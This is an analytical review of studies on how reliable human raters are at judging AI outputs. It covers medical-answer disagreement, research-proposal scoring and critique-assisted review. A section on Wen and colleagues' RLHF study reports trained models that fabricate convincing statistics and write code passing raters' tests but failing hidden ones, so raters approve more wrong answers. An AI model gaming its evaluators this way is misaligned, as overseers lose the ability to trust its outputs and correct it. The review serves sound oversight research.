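Physicians who don't know a patient's age or other medicines have to make assumptions, and these can differ. The missing facts would have to come from a better-written test case rather than more medical training. Their absence has a large effect on disagreement for the prompts concerned, but the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

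Much of the rest could come from physicians who would judge the same case differently a second time. No physician judged a case twice, so the data can't show how often this would happen. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Disagreement about borderline answers

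Borgohain and Mariathas also report that physicians disagree most about borderline answers and agree more about clearly good and clearly bad ones. They measured quality by the share of physicians' judgements that were passes. Disagreement was 38.5% where that share was below half and 1.9% where it was above 94%.

Part of this pattern is true by definition, because quality and disagreement are both measured from the same verdicts. When two physicians disagree on a case, one verdict is a fail. If 94% of the verdicts in a group of cases are passes, the physicians can have disagreed on at most 12% of the cases, however carelessly they judged. In a group with a pass rate near one half, they can disagree on far more.

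To reduce the circularity, Borgohain and Mariathas ran a leave-one-out check, which predicts disagreement on each case from a quality score that excludes that case. Quality then explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%. The remaining effect is still too large to be chance in a data set of this size. They warn that some circularity may remain because cases from the same prompt share answers.

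The check doesn't remove the base-rate effect either. An answer that passes most other criteria will probably pass this one too, so two physicians who ignored the details would agree on it more often than on a mediocre answer. The evidence is also weaker for the side of the U with low pass rates. The group with the lowest pass rates mixes hopeless answers with borderline ones, so we can't tell from its 38.5% whether physicians agree about the hopeless ones.

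### Two answers that both pass

Raters can largely agree on whether very good medical answers pass and still struggle to compare outputs as they improve. A pass-or-fail verdict depends on how far an answer is from the pass mark, while a comparison depends on how far apart two answers are.

Thurstone's model can represent both. Quality is measured in multiples of the rater's noise, with the pass mark at zero. The table shows pairs of answers, always half a unit apart, at levels of quality from far below the pass mark to far above it.

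| Quality of the worse answer | Quality of the better answer | Same pass-or-fail verdict on the worse | Same pass-or-fail verdict on the better | Same choice of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.5 | over 99% | 99% | 54% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 57% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 88% | 96% | 54% |
| 3 | 3.5 | over 99% | over 99% | 54% |

In the bottom row, two physicians almost always agree that both answers are acceptable but barely agree on which is better. Their agreement on acceptability is useful to anyone deciding whether a model is good enough to use. But as with the French example sentences, identical labels offer little to a developer who wants to train the model to improve further.

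Adding more criteria can restore some of the lost detail. If two good answers meet eighteen and sixteen of twenty requirements, their totals separate them. But only the criteria on which the answers differ contribute to that separation. When one answer barely meets such a criterion and the other barely fails it, the comparison depends on borderline judgments, on which physicians disagree most.

Comparisons with a human professional fall between the two kinds of judgement. The professional's deliverable works like a pass mark, but the rater also has to judge its quality. Agreement should be lowest when the model's work is about as good as the professional's and rise again once the model is clearly better. Under the assumptions behind the earlier table, agreement would return to 86%, the same as for GPT-4o, if a model won 87.5% of comparisons. That increase would not mean that raters had become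 better at telling two strong models apart.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models so that the benchmark stays difficult as the field advances. This would keep the win rate informative, but it would also keep the comparisons close to an even split, where raters agree least and individual verdicts are least reliable.

### Research proposals with no established answer

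A physician can compare a medical answer with established practice, but a rater judging a research proposal has to predict how the research would turn out and whether the result would matter. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected such judgements from ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts about open problems. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores and confidence. The pairs did not talk to each other, so agreement between them is a fair test of whether discussion helped.

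The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair:

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was close to chance before and after. Only the strongly confident judgements made after discussion were clearly better than chance. Even for these, the evidence that discussion helped is weak, because the difference between 59% before discussion (76 comparisons) and 68% after (65 comparisons) is only about 1.1 standard errors. Discussion may mainly have taught researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence, since they could also revise their confidence ratings.

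Agreement was higher for pairs that the confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, rising from 68% to 83% within prompts and from 64% to 79% across prompts. This fits the small-gap explanation, and the test is fair because the gap comes from one researcher's scores and the agreement from other researchers' judgments. However, the 83% is based on only 19 comparisons, about one in twenty of those made after discussion.

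Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from pairs of this kind. They kept pairs with strongly confident verdicts and a gap of at least two points, used each proposal at most ten times, and ended with 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate how well experts do on these pairs, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other pair and checked whether the higher score went to the proposal the label favoured. It did 77% of the time across the 85 pairs without a tie, and 83% of the time across the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals.

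Baig and colleagues call the 77% an estimate of expert accuracy, but it is an agreement rate, because the labels are one expert's opinions. If the labels and the other researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, 77% agreement would mean each was right about 87% of the time. Shared errors about which research is promising would make the true figure lower. Baig and colleagues also used the same researchers' agreement to confirm their choice of filters, so the 77% may be slightly too high.

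Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why researchers disagreed. Using a language model to sort the transcripts, Baig and colleagues found these causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work or how future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
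| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading could remove the misreadings. The researchers had little time. One reader, commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, estimated about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Deeper expertise would help those who had missed earlier work. But the two largest causes of disagreement would remain, because careful specialists also differ about what matters and about experiments that nobody has run.

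The AI models that Baig and colleagues tested matched the labels less often than the researchers did. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and most models were indistinguishable from chance. The comparison favours the humans, because they had discussed their judgements while each model worked alone. In the LessWrong comments, one author accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

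Part of the models' shortfall was plainly error. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this, and hiding the prompt raised their scores by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs. The rest is harder to interpret, because a model that predicted experimental results better than the researchers would also disagree with their labels, and the benchmark would count each disagreement as a mistake. Baig and colleagues mention other studies that judge research ideas by their experimental results. Such results could settle many disputes about what would work, but not about which problems matter most.

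## Tests in which the correct answer is known

The researchers who scored safety proposals for Baig and colleagues could check their verdicts only against each other's. If all ten had overrated the same kind of proposal, nothing in the data would have shown it. Detecting a shared error requires knowing the right answer independently of the raters, so a few studies use questions with definite answers, such as whether a program works.

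Some answer keys come from running a program or checking a sum, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Others come from people with more time or training than the raters, and the test won't reveal any mistake those people share with the raters.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's outputs, from before and after feedback training, with an answer key. The first task came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. The gold labels (the answers that count as correct) came from three to five people who had no time limit. The second task came from APPS, a programming benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed every unit test for its problem.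 Each unit test checks that a given input produces the right output, and problems had 34 tests on average.

Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of arguments about such questions (the task-specific reward), and the other on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena (the general reward). They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they imitated a human checker. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests. Human verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

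Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the QuALITY answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 and 20 people respectively and dropped the careless ones, including some who simply agreed with the model. They paid the evaluators more for correct verdicts and did not tell them which version of the model had written an output.

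| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that raters approved: before training | After training | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken: before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues report that the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% on both. The models' true correctness barely changed.

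The approval figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a difference in question difficulty can't explain the rise. The sample had about 100 such questions per task. If each version's answer to each question got one verdict, the standard error of a change is about 7 points, and the three increases are 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

The share of mistaken verdicts rose under both rewards. Raters becoming more lenient about everything would not explain this, because about half the QuALITY answers were wrong, so equal leniency towards right and wrong answers would have left the share unchanged. Under the task-specific reward it passed 50%, which is worse than tossing a coin. However, Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, and so as a mistake whenever the answer was right.

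Agreement between raters would have been misleading here. Suppose every rater had the same chance of approving each wrong answer. Under the general reward, two raters would have agreed on 50% of the wrong answers before training and 58% after it, while their accuracy on those answers fell from 53% to 30%. Someone who measured only agreement would have concluded that the answers had become easier to judge. After training, a majority of three raters would have approved 79% of the wrong answers, compared with 70% for one rater.

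Low effort doesn't explain the change. The QuALITY raters used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible raters don't explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers.

The time limit probably explains why so many verdicts were mistaken. Reading a whole QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, and readers had only three. People without a time limit had supplied the gold labels, so judging the answers correctly was within human ability.

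### How the outputs changed

The QuALITY model invented evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the original model defended the wrong answer with loose reasoning about publishers' costs. The trained model defended the same answer with what looked like quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which raters spotted easily.

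The trained version's programs were better at passing the tests that people write. In one case, the first version's program failed the rater's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained version's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained version's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters struggled to read them and relied on tests instead. These programs also contained fewer of the out-of-range errors that raters looked for first.

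This can happen without a model intending to mislead anyone. Training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model can't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones, a wrong output scores well unless it has an obvious flaw, so training removes the obvious flaws.

Wen and colleagues tested this account by training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less. The QuALITY arguments were mostly unconvincing and left raters unsure, while raters of the programs became more confident and better calibrated.

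Other research suggests which flaws raters are likely to miss. Human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, features that a wrong answer can also have. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on chains of reasoning with planted flaws. Both had more trouble detecting omissions than contradictions or fabrications, because an omission leaves nothing in the text to point to.

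### Objections to the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the QuALITY reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but not for being correct. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

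Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped, entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also have mattered.

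Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real reviewers can't check long sources either. That is true of many reviewers, but the original paper presents the set-up as ordinary feedback training and does not mention the limits. A developer who noticed that a model had no access to the text it was being asked about would fix the problem.

The objections therefore seriously weaken the claim that ordinary feedback training makes models misleading. They do less to weaken the human results, in which raters who had the full passage still approved more of one set of wrong answers than of another. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is still unknown how often raters would approve the 28% of answers that the corrected model gets wrong.

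The APPS result is less open to criticism. The experiment cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this part. The result's main weakness is that it depends on ten raters. A test for a rise in their error rates gave *p* = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Crowd verdicts on factual claims

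In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested raters on claims that Google's Gemini had made to real users. The 475 raters, recruited online, judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers written in late 2023 and early 2024 were accurate, and could search the web. The gold labels were the majority verdicts of three specially trained fact-checkers.

Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict was right on 80.6% of sentences. Each sentence had about five ratings. Five raters with the same accuracy and independent errors would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time, so the mistakes must have been concentrated on certain sentences. Either most raters made the same mistake on those sentences, or the sentences were so hard that everyone guessed. We can't tell which from the averages, but the split of votes on each sentence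 would help.

An AI system that searched for evidence was wrong on 12.3% of the same sentences, compared with 19.4% for the crowd. Verdicts were either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so when the crowd and the AI system disagreed, exactly one was right. If they were never wrong on the same sentence, the crowd was wrong in 61% of their disagreements. Any overlap in their mistakes would make that share larger, so 61% is a minimum. On the 1,638 sentences about which the AI system was more confident, the same calculation gives a minimum of 70%. On the other 280, the crowd was right more often, on 71.3% of sentences compared with 60.5% for the AI system.

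A developer who used crowd verdicts to grade this AI system would therefore have marked many of its correct verdicts as mistakes. But in a later round with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy rose to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to practice, although better raters may also have been more likely to return.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a broader comparison. Their 3,957 items included factual questions, plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out, and conversations in which a model might be lying. Three raters answered each item without help, and the committee's verdict was their most common answer. The table compares these verdicts with those of Claude Sonnet, which answered the same items separately.

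| | Committee right | Committee wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

The committees were right on 62.5% of all items, about 76% of the items Sonnet got right, and 37% of those it got wrong. So they were less reliable on the items where a correction would have been most useful. When only one of the two, Sonnet or the committee, was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time.

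These raters never saw Sonnet's answers, so the 37% doesn't mean that Sonnet misled anyone. Some items were probably hard for everyone. The 37% also isn't clearly worse than guessing, since some items required four correct true-or-false verdicts, and a guesser would get all four right only once in sixteen tries.

Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. In one dataset, committees recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans when the plans were detailed. People's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with Gemini's (0.60). This supports the earlier suspicion that when AI judges agree, they may be making the same errors.

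### Whether errors get harder to spot as models improve

A direct test would show people the mistakes of a weak model and a strong one and count how many they catch. But a strong model makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, so more of its mistakes are on hard ones. Suppose raters catch 80% of errors on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, whichever model made them:

| | Errors on easy questions | Errors on hard questions | Share of all errors caught |
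|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| Strong model | 2 | 18 | 44% |

Detection falls by 16 points even though the two models' errors are equally convincing. A study can isolate the effect of the model only by comparing wrong answers to the same questions, as Wen and colleagues did. But their trained models were not more accurate, so their result shows that errors can become harder to spot without any gain in ability.

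In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They could reliably tell the untrained model's right solutions from its wrong ones, but became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on and its ability improved. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

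The solutions had become longer, often solving a problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. A contractor who can't follow a solution in 45 seconds may know that they are guessing. The arguments in Wen and colleagues' study were convincing, and a rater who reads a fluent but false argument may feel sure that it is correct.

The result also differs from Wen and colleagues' finding that rewarding correct programs left raters better calibrated. A reward for correctness alone doesn't favour outputs that are easy to check, so it can make them more or less readable. The programmers who rated the code could also run it, which the maths contractors could not do with a solution.

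Kirchner and colleagues prevented the loss in a second experiment by also rewarding the model for solutions that a much smaller model accepted as correct. By the end, contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as the untrained model's. It solved many more problems than the untrained model, but keeping its solutions readable meant that it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Higher ability therefore doesn't have to make a model's work harder to judge.

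The widest comparison, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), covers seven models and five benchmarks. It measures whether a model's justification for its answer helps a rater decide if the answer is right. Larger models and models with more post-training were much more accurate, but their justifications were no more useful to raters, and sometimes less useful, particularly when the answer was wrong. Changing the style of the justifications or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence did not help either.

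Most of the raters in that study were AI models, with a small supporting human study. The paper leaves for future work how much depends on the justification and how much on the model's ability. Its results fit the idea that people catch a smaller share of stronger models' errors, but no one has yet shown this in a study that combines human raters, a range of models and questions of fixed difficulty.

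### Limits of an answer key

Even good answer keys contain mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. Suppose a model is right on 97% of yes-or-no questions and the key is right on 95%, with unrelated errors. The model's answer will then differ from the key on 7.7% of questions, and the model will be right in 63% of those cases. Raters who approve these correct answers will count as having missed an error. Shi and colleagues required keys to be at least 90% accurate, which is sensible for their tasks, where Sonnet was right about two thirds of the time, but far too low for a model that is nearly always right.

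Because researchers need errors to study, they also exclude the strongest performances. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks, and their most common reason for rejecting one was that a model already did too well on it. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. The remaining tasks are still hard for current models, so the results provide little evidence about rare mistakes in otherwise excellent work. A rater who expects one answer in three to be wrong may read more suspiciously than one who expects one in fifty.

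Tasks with a definite answer are also unlike most of the work that raters judge. A program that fails one unit test in 34 counts as wrong on APPS, but a report with one minor error may still be the better of two reports. Some of the causes of raters' mistakes probably carry over, since raters of open-ended work can also run out of time or mistake a false citation for evidence, but the size of the effect may differ. Raters have fewer ways to check open-ended answers, which could make their judgements worse, but they may not need to catch every error to choose the better answer.

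Nor do these tests show whether people can compare two correct outputs, which is a separate problem, as with medical answers that both pass.

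## Experiments that give raters a written critique

Tests with an answer key show that raters miss errors, but not whether they could recognise those errors with help. Some researchers have tested this by giving raters a written critique of the answer. If a rater gives an answer full marks, reads in the critique that it contradicts its source, checks, and lowers the mark, then the original label was wrong because the rater had not found an error they were able to recognise.

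A changed verdict doesn't prove there was a flaw. Raters may lower a mark because a false complaint sounded plausible, or because they assumed that a critique must have some merit. These experiments are therefore informative only to the extent that researchers can tell correct critiques from merely persuasive ones.

### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique added that the setting was a video game. In the main experiment, contractors listed as many flaws as they could in three kinds of summary: one by a model, one by a person writing honestly, and one by the same person trying to hide a flaw. Some contractors worked alone, while others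 saw up to eight critiques by the model and could adopt any with one click.

Contractors who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also reported more flaws they considered major or critical. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for contractors working alone. They also rated those summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, which raters find especially hard to notice.

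The deliberately misleading summaries are the best evidence that these flaws were real, because their writers had recorded what was wrong. Contractors found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The writers also judged how many of the contractors' complaints were valid. The share was almost the same with critiques (71%) as without (73%), but contractors complained more when they had critiques. Valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Some of the fall in ratings could therefore have come from invalid complaints.

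Contractors also reported more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier trial, they listed 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. The increase could mean that each batch of critiques contained some new and correct points, or that contractors accepted a fixed share of the critiques whether or not they were correct.

Critiques can lower ratings without changing which output wins a comparison. If they took 0.7 points off every summary, a reward model trained on comparisons would learn nothing new. Saunders and colleagues had first tried using critiques to help contractors with comparisons. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted contractors as correct and checked whether critiques brought a single contractor closer to it. Critiques written by people did, but critiques written by the model gave only a small improvement, within the noise.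 If all five contractors had missed a flaw, however, a contractor who noticed it with the help of a critique would have counted as wrong.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Contractors found no flaw in more than 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. The stronger models must have made fewer mistakes, which explains part of the difference. But their remaining flaws were probably subtler too, because even among summaries in which contractors had found a flaw, a given model was less likely to write a helpful critique of a larger model's summary. Larger models were still better than smaller ones at criticising their own summaries, because their skill as critics grew faster than the difficulty of the task.

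### Noticing a flaw and putting it into words

A critique can help a rater only with flaws that the critic can explain. To see how much a model notices but doesn't explain, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities, which they call generation, discrimination and critique. They measured all three by the quality of the answers that result:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers, and its own estimate of whether each contains a flaw decides which to keep.
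- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are, and keeps the answer with the less serious ones.

The researchers could then measure how often the chosen answer beat the model's first answer. Choosing at random would give 50%, and choosing perfectly would give only 75%, because half the time the first answer is already the better one, which counts as a tie, or half a win.

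Choosing summaries by the model's own estimate of their quality worked better than having people choose with the help of its critiques, and the gap did not close as models grew. The model apparently detected signs of a poor summary that it did not mention in its critiques. Some of these signs may not be flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries tend to be poor. They also relied on unassisted people to judge the chosen summaries, although their main experiment had shown that such people miss flaws. Critiques also did worse than the model's estimate on a logic puzzle, but they did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. For those tasks, a program with access to the right answer checked the critiques, which gave them an advantage.

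People may also judge more harshly than their written reasons suggest. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) had an AI system infer ratings from four reviews of a conference paper. It inferred a 6 where the reviewer had given a 3, an 8 where the reviewer had given a 6, and the correct rating for the other two. Someone who read only the harshest reviewer's critique would have had little reason to give the paper a 3. However, the AI system also flagged that critique as superficial and inaccurate, and four reviews are too few to establish a pattern.

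### Bugs in computer code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to write critiques. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

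When other contractors reviewed the code without help, they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. They came from the same pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, then because of gaps in their knowledge (of a particular code library, for example), and then because the bugs were difficult. Only the gaps in knowledge clearly suggest a limit to the contractors' skill, and a contractor who had written a longer review might have found more bugs without help. The comparison probably overstates how many bugs contractors miss in ordinary labeling, because the inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than the ones contractors had caught in ChatGPT's own code.

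These critiques can catch real bugs, but their main weakness is that they also raise doubtful objections, as one example shows. A user asked for a function that opens only files inside a folder called "safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that folder's name, so a file in a folder called "safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT identified this security hole and suggested a better check. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, though the request gave no clear reason to consider that a fault.

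The critic models raised many more trivial complaints than people did, and invented more bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a real bug, but also an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they did not know which setting would produce the best labels.

Contractors also edited critiques that CriticGPT had written. The edited critiques were more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's and more than the contractors' own. On code with naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred the edited critiques to purely human ones in 60% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's to purely human ones in 63%, a difference small enough to be noise. The contractors who edited therefore mainly removed false or petty complaints, and seldom added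 a problem that CriticGPT had missed.

### Answers that a first rater had called "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had already labelled "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques and gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

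The 6% figure alone would suggest that the labels were reliable, since 94% of second opinions did not seriously contradict the first, but the 24% figure suggests that many raters were missing the same flaws. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it doesn't mean that 24% of all "flawless" labels were wrong. The 6% figure covers answers that nobody had picked out as suspect, so comparing the two doesn't show that critiques made raters four times as likely to notice a problem.

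McAleese and colleagues don't report the share of "flawless" answers that CriticGPT flagged. The strength of the comparison depends on that share, so the table gives some possible values. The last column assumes that the 6% figure applies to the same pool of answers, and that CriticGPT flagged every answer that a second rater would have marked down without help.

| Share of "flawless" answers flagged | Marked down with a critique, as a share of all "flawless" answers | Most that second raters could have marked down among flagged answers without a critique |
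|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 60% |
| 25% | 6% | 24% |
| 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 80% | 19% | 7.5% |

If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers or fewer, the whole result could be explained by it selecting answers that second raters would have marked down without a critique. The first labels would still be doubtful, but the critiques might not have changed anyone's mind. If it flagged half, second raters without critiques would have marked down at most 12% of the flagged answers, so the critiques must account for at least half of the 24%. A randomised trial would avoid this uncertainty by using only flagged answers and showing the critique to half of the raters.

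Such a trial would still not show whether the critiques were right. Contractors did not report a substantial problem in 76% of the flagged cases, so they were not automatically agreeing with the critic. However, these answers had no inserted bugs and no answer key, and some of the problems contractors reported in the other 24% may be flaws the critic invented. Giving contractors false critiques of answers known to be good would show how often they accept invented flaws.

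### Agreement about critiques

Saunders and colleagues report that, in a summarization task, contractors agreed about 75% of the time when comparing two critiques and about as often when comparing two answers. Judging critiques was therefore no less noisy than judging answers, even though giving raters critiques assumes that a critique is easier to judge than the output.

In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors agreed more when they had a description of a known bug, which the researchers call a reference bug. They agreed most on whether a critique mentioned that bug, and less on whether the critique was thorough or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for real, low-rated code without a reference bug. Without one, they had to decide whether each alleged problem existed, how serious it was, and whether the critique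 had missed something worse.

The researchers then trained critics only on comparisons for unmodified code, leaving out all the inserted bugs. These critics were much worse at finding both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that low agreement produced a worse reward model, which then trained a worse critic. This may be right, but many unmodified answers contain no serious bug, so the critics also had fewer serious bugs to learn from. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had kept the inserted bugs and hidden only their descriptions from the contractors, and if they had measured the loss with human evaluators instead of GPT-4.

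### When the correct answer is known

McAleese and colleagues also tested critiques on problems from programming competitions. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions per problem to find pairs that were hard for people, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each critique, and it could not find the bugs. Critiques do not help raters when the problem is too hard for the critic. The critic was an early version, so a stronger one might have done better.

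In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues asked 32 graduates to answer exam questions that were too hard for most of them. The graduates worked either alone, with two answers by an AI model, with those answers and the model's critiques of them, or with all of these and the model's critiques of the critiques. The table shows the percentage of questions they got right in three sets of trials.

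| Exam and AI model | Alone | With AI answers | With critiques too | With critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per exam, so critiques added only two, one and five correct answers, and the extra layer of critiques reduced the number correct by one, three and two. With so few questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 6 points. Wen, Lou and colleagues found larger gains when people critiqued other people's work, and they consider the results encouraging for the idea that judging a critique is easier than judging an answer. The trials with AI outputs support that idea only weakly.

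Jain and colleagues had more data and could separate the effect of evidence from the effect of an opinion. They gave raters different kinds of help with the 280 claims on which their AI fact-checker was least confident, where it was right 60.5% of the time. Some raters saw only its searches and the passages it had selected, while others also saw its reasoning and verdict.

When raters saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims that the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not fall on the rest (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). When they also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the fact-checker was right, but significantly less often than unassisted raters if it was wrong. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out.

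The general condition is simple. Suppose an assistant is right on a share *q* of items, raises raters' accuracy by *g* on those items, and lowers it by *l* on the others. It helps overall only if

*qg* > (1 − *q*)*l*.

In this case *q* was 0.605 and *g* was about 15 points, so a loss of 22 or 23 points on the other claims would cancel the gain. An assistant that is right 95% of the time could raise accuracy even if raters followed it blindly, but their labels would then match its verdicts and could not be used to correct its mistakes.

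In a later round, when raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer made a significant difference, and the full report with the fact-checker's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than those who worked alone. By then, raters could probably find much of the evidence themselves, so the fact-checker helped them less but could still mislead them.

### Confidence in an assistant that is usually right

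Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. The questions covered law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants already knew the answers.

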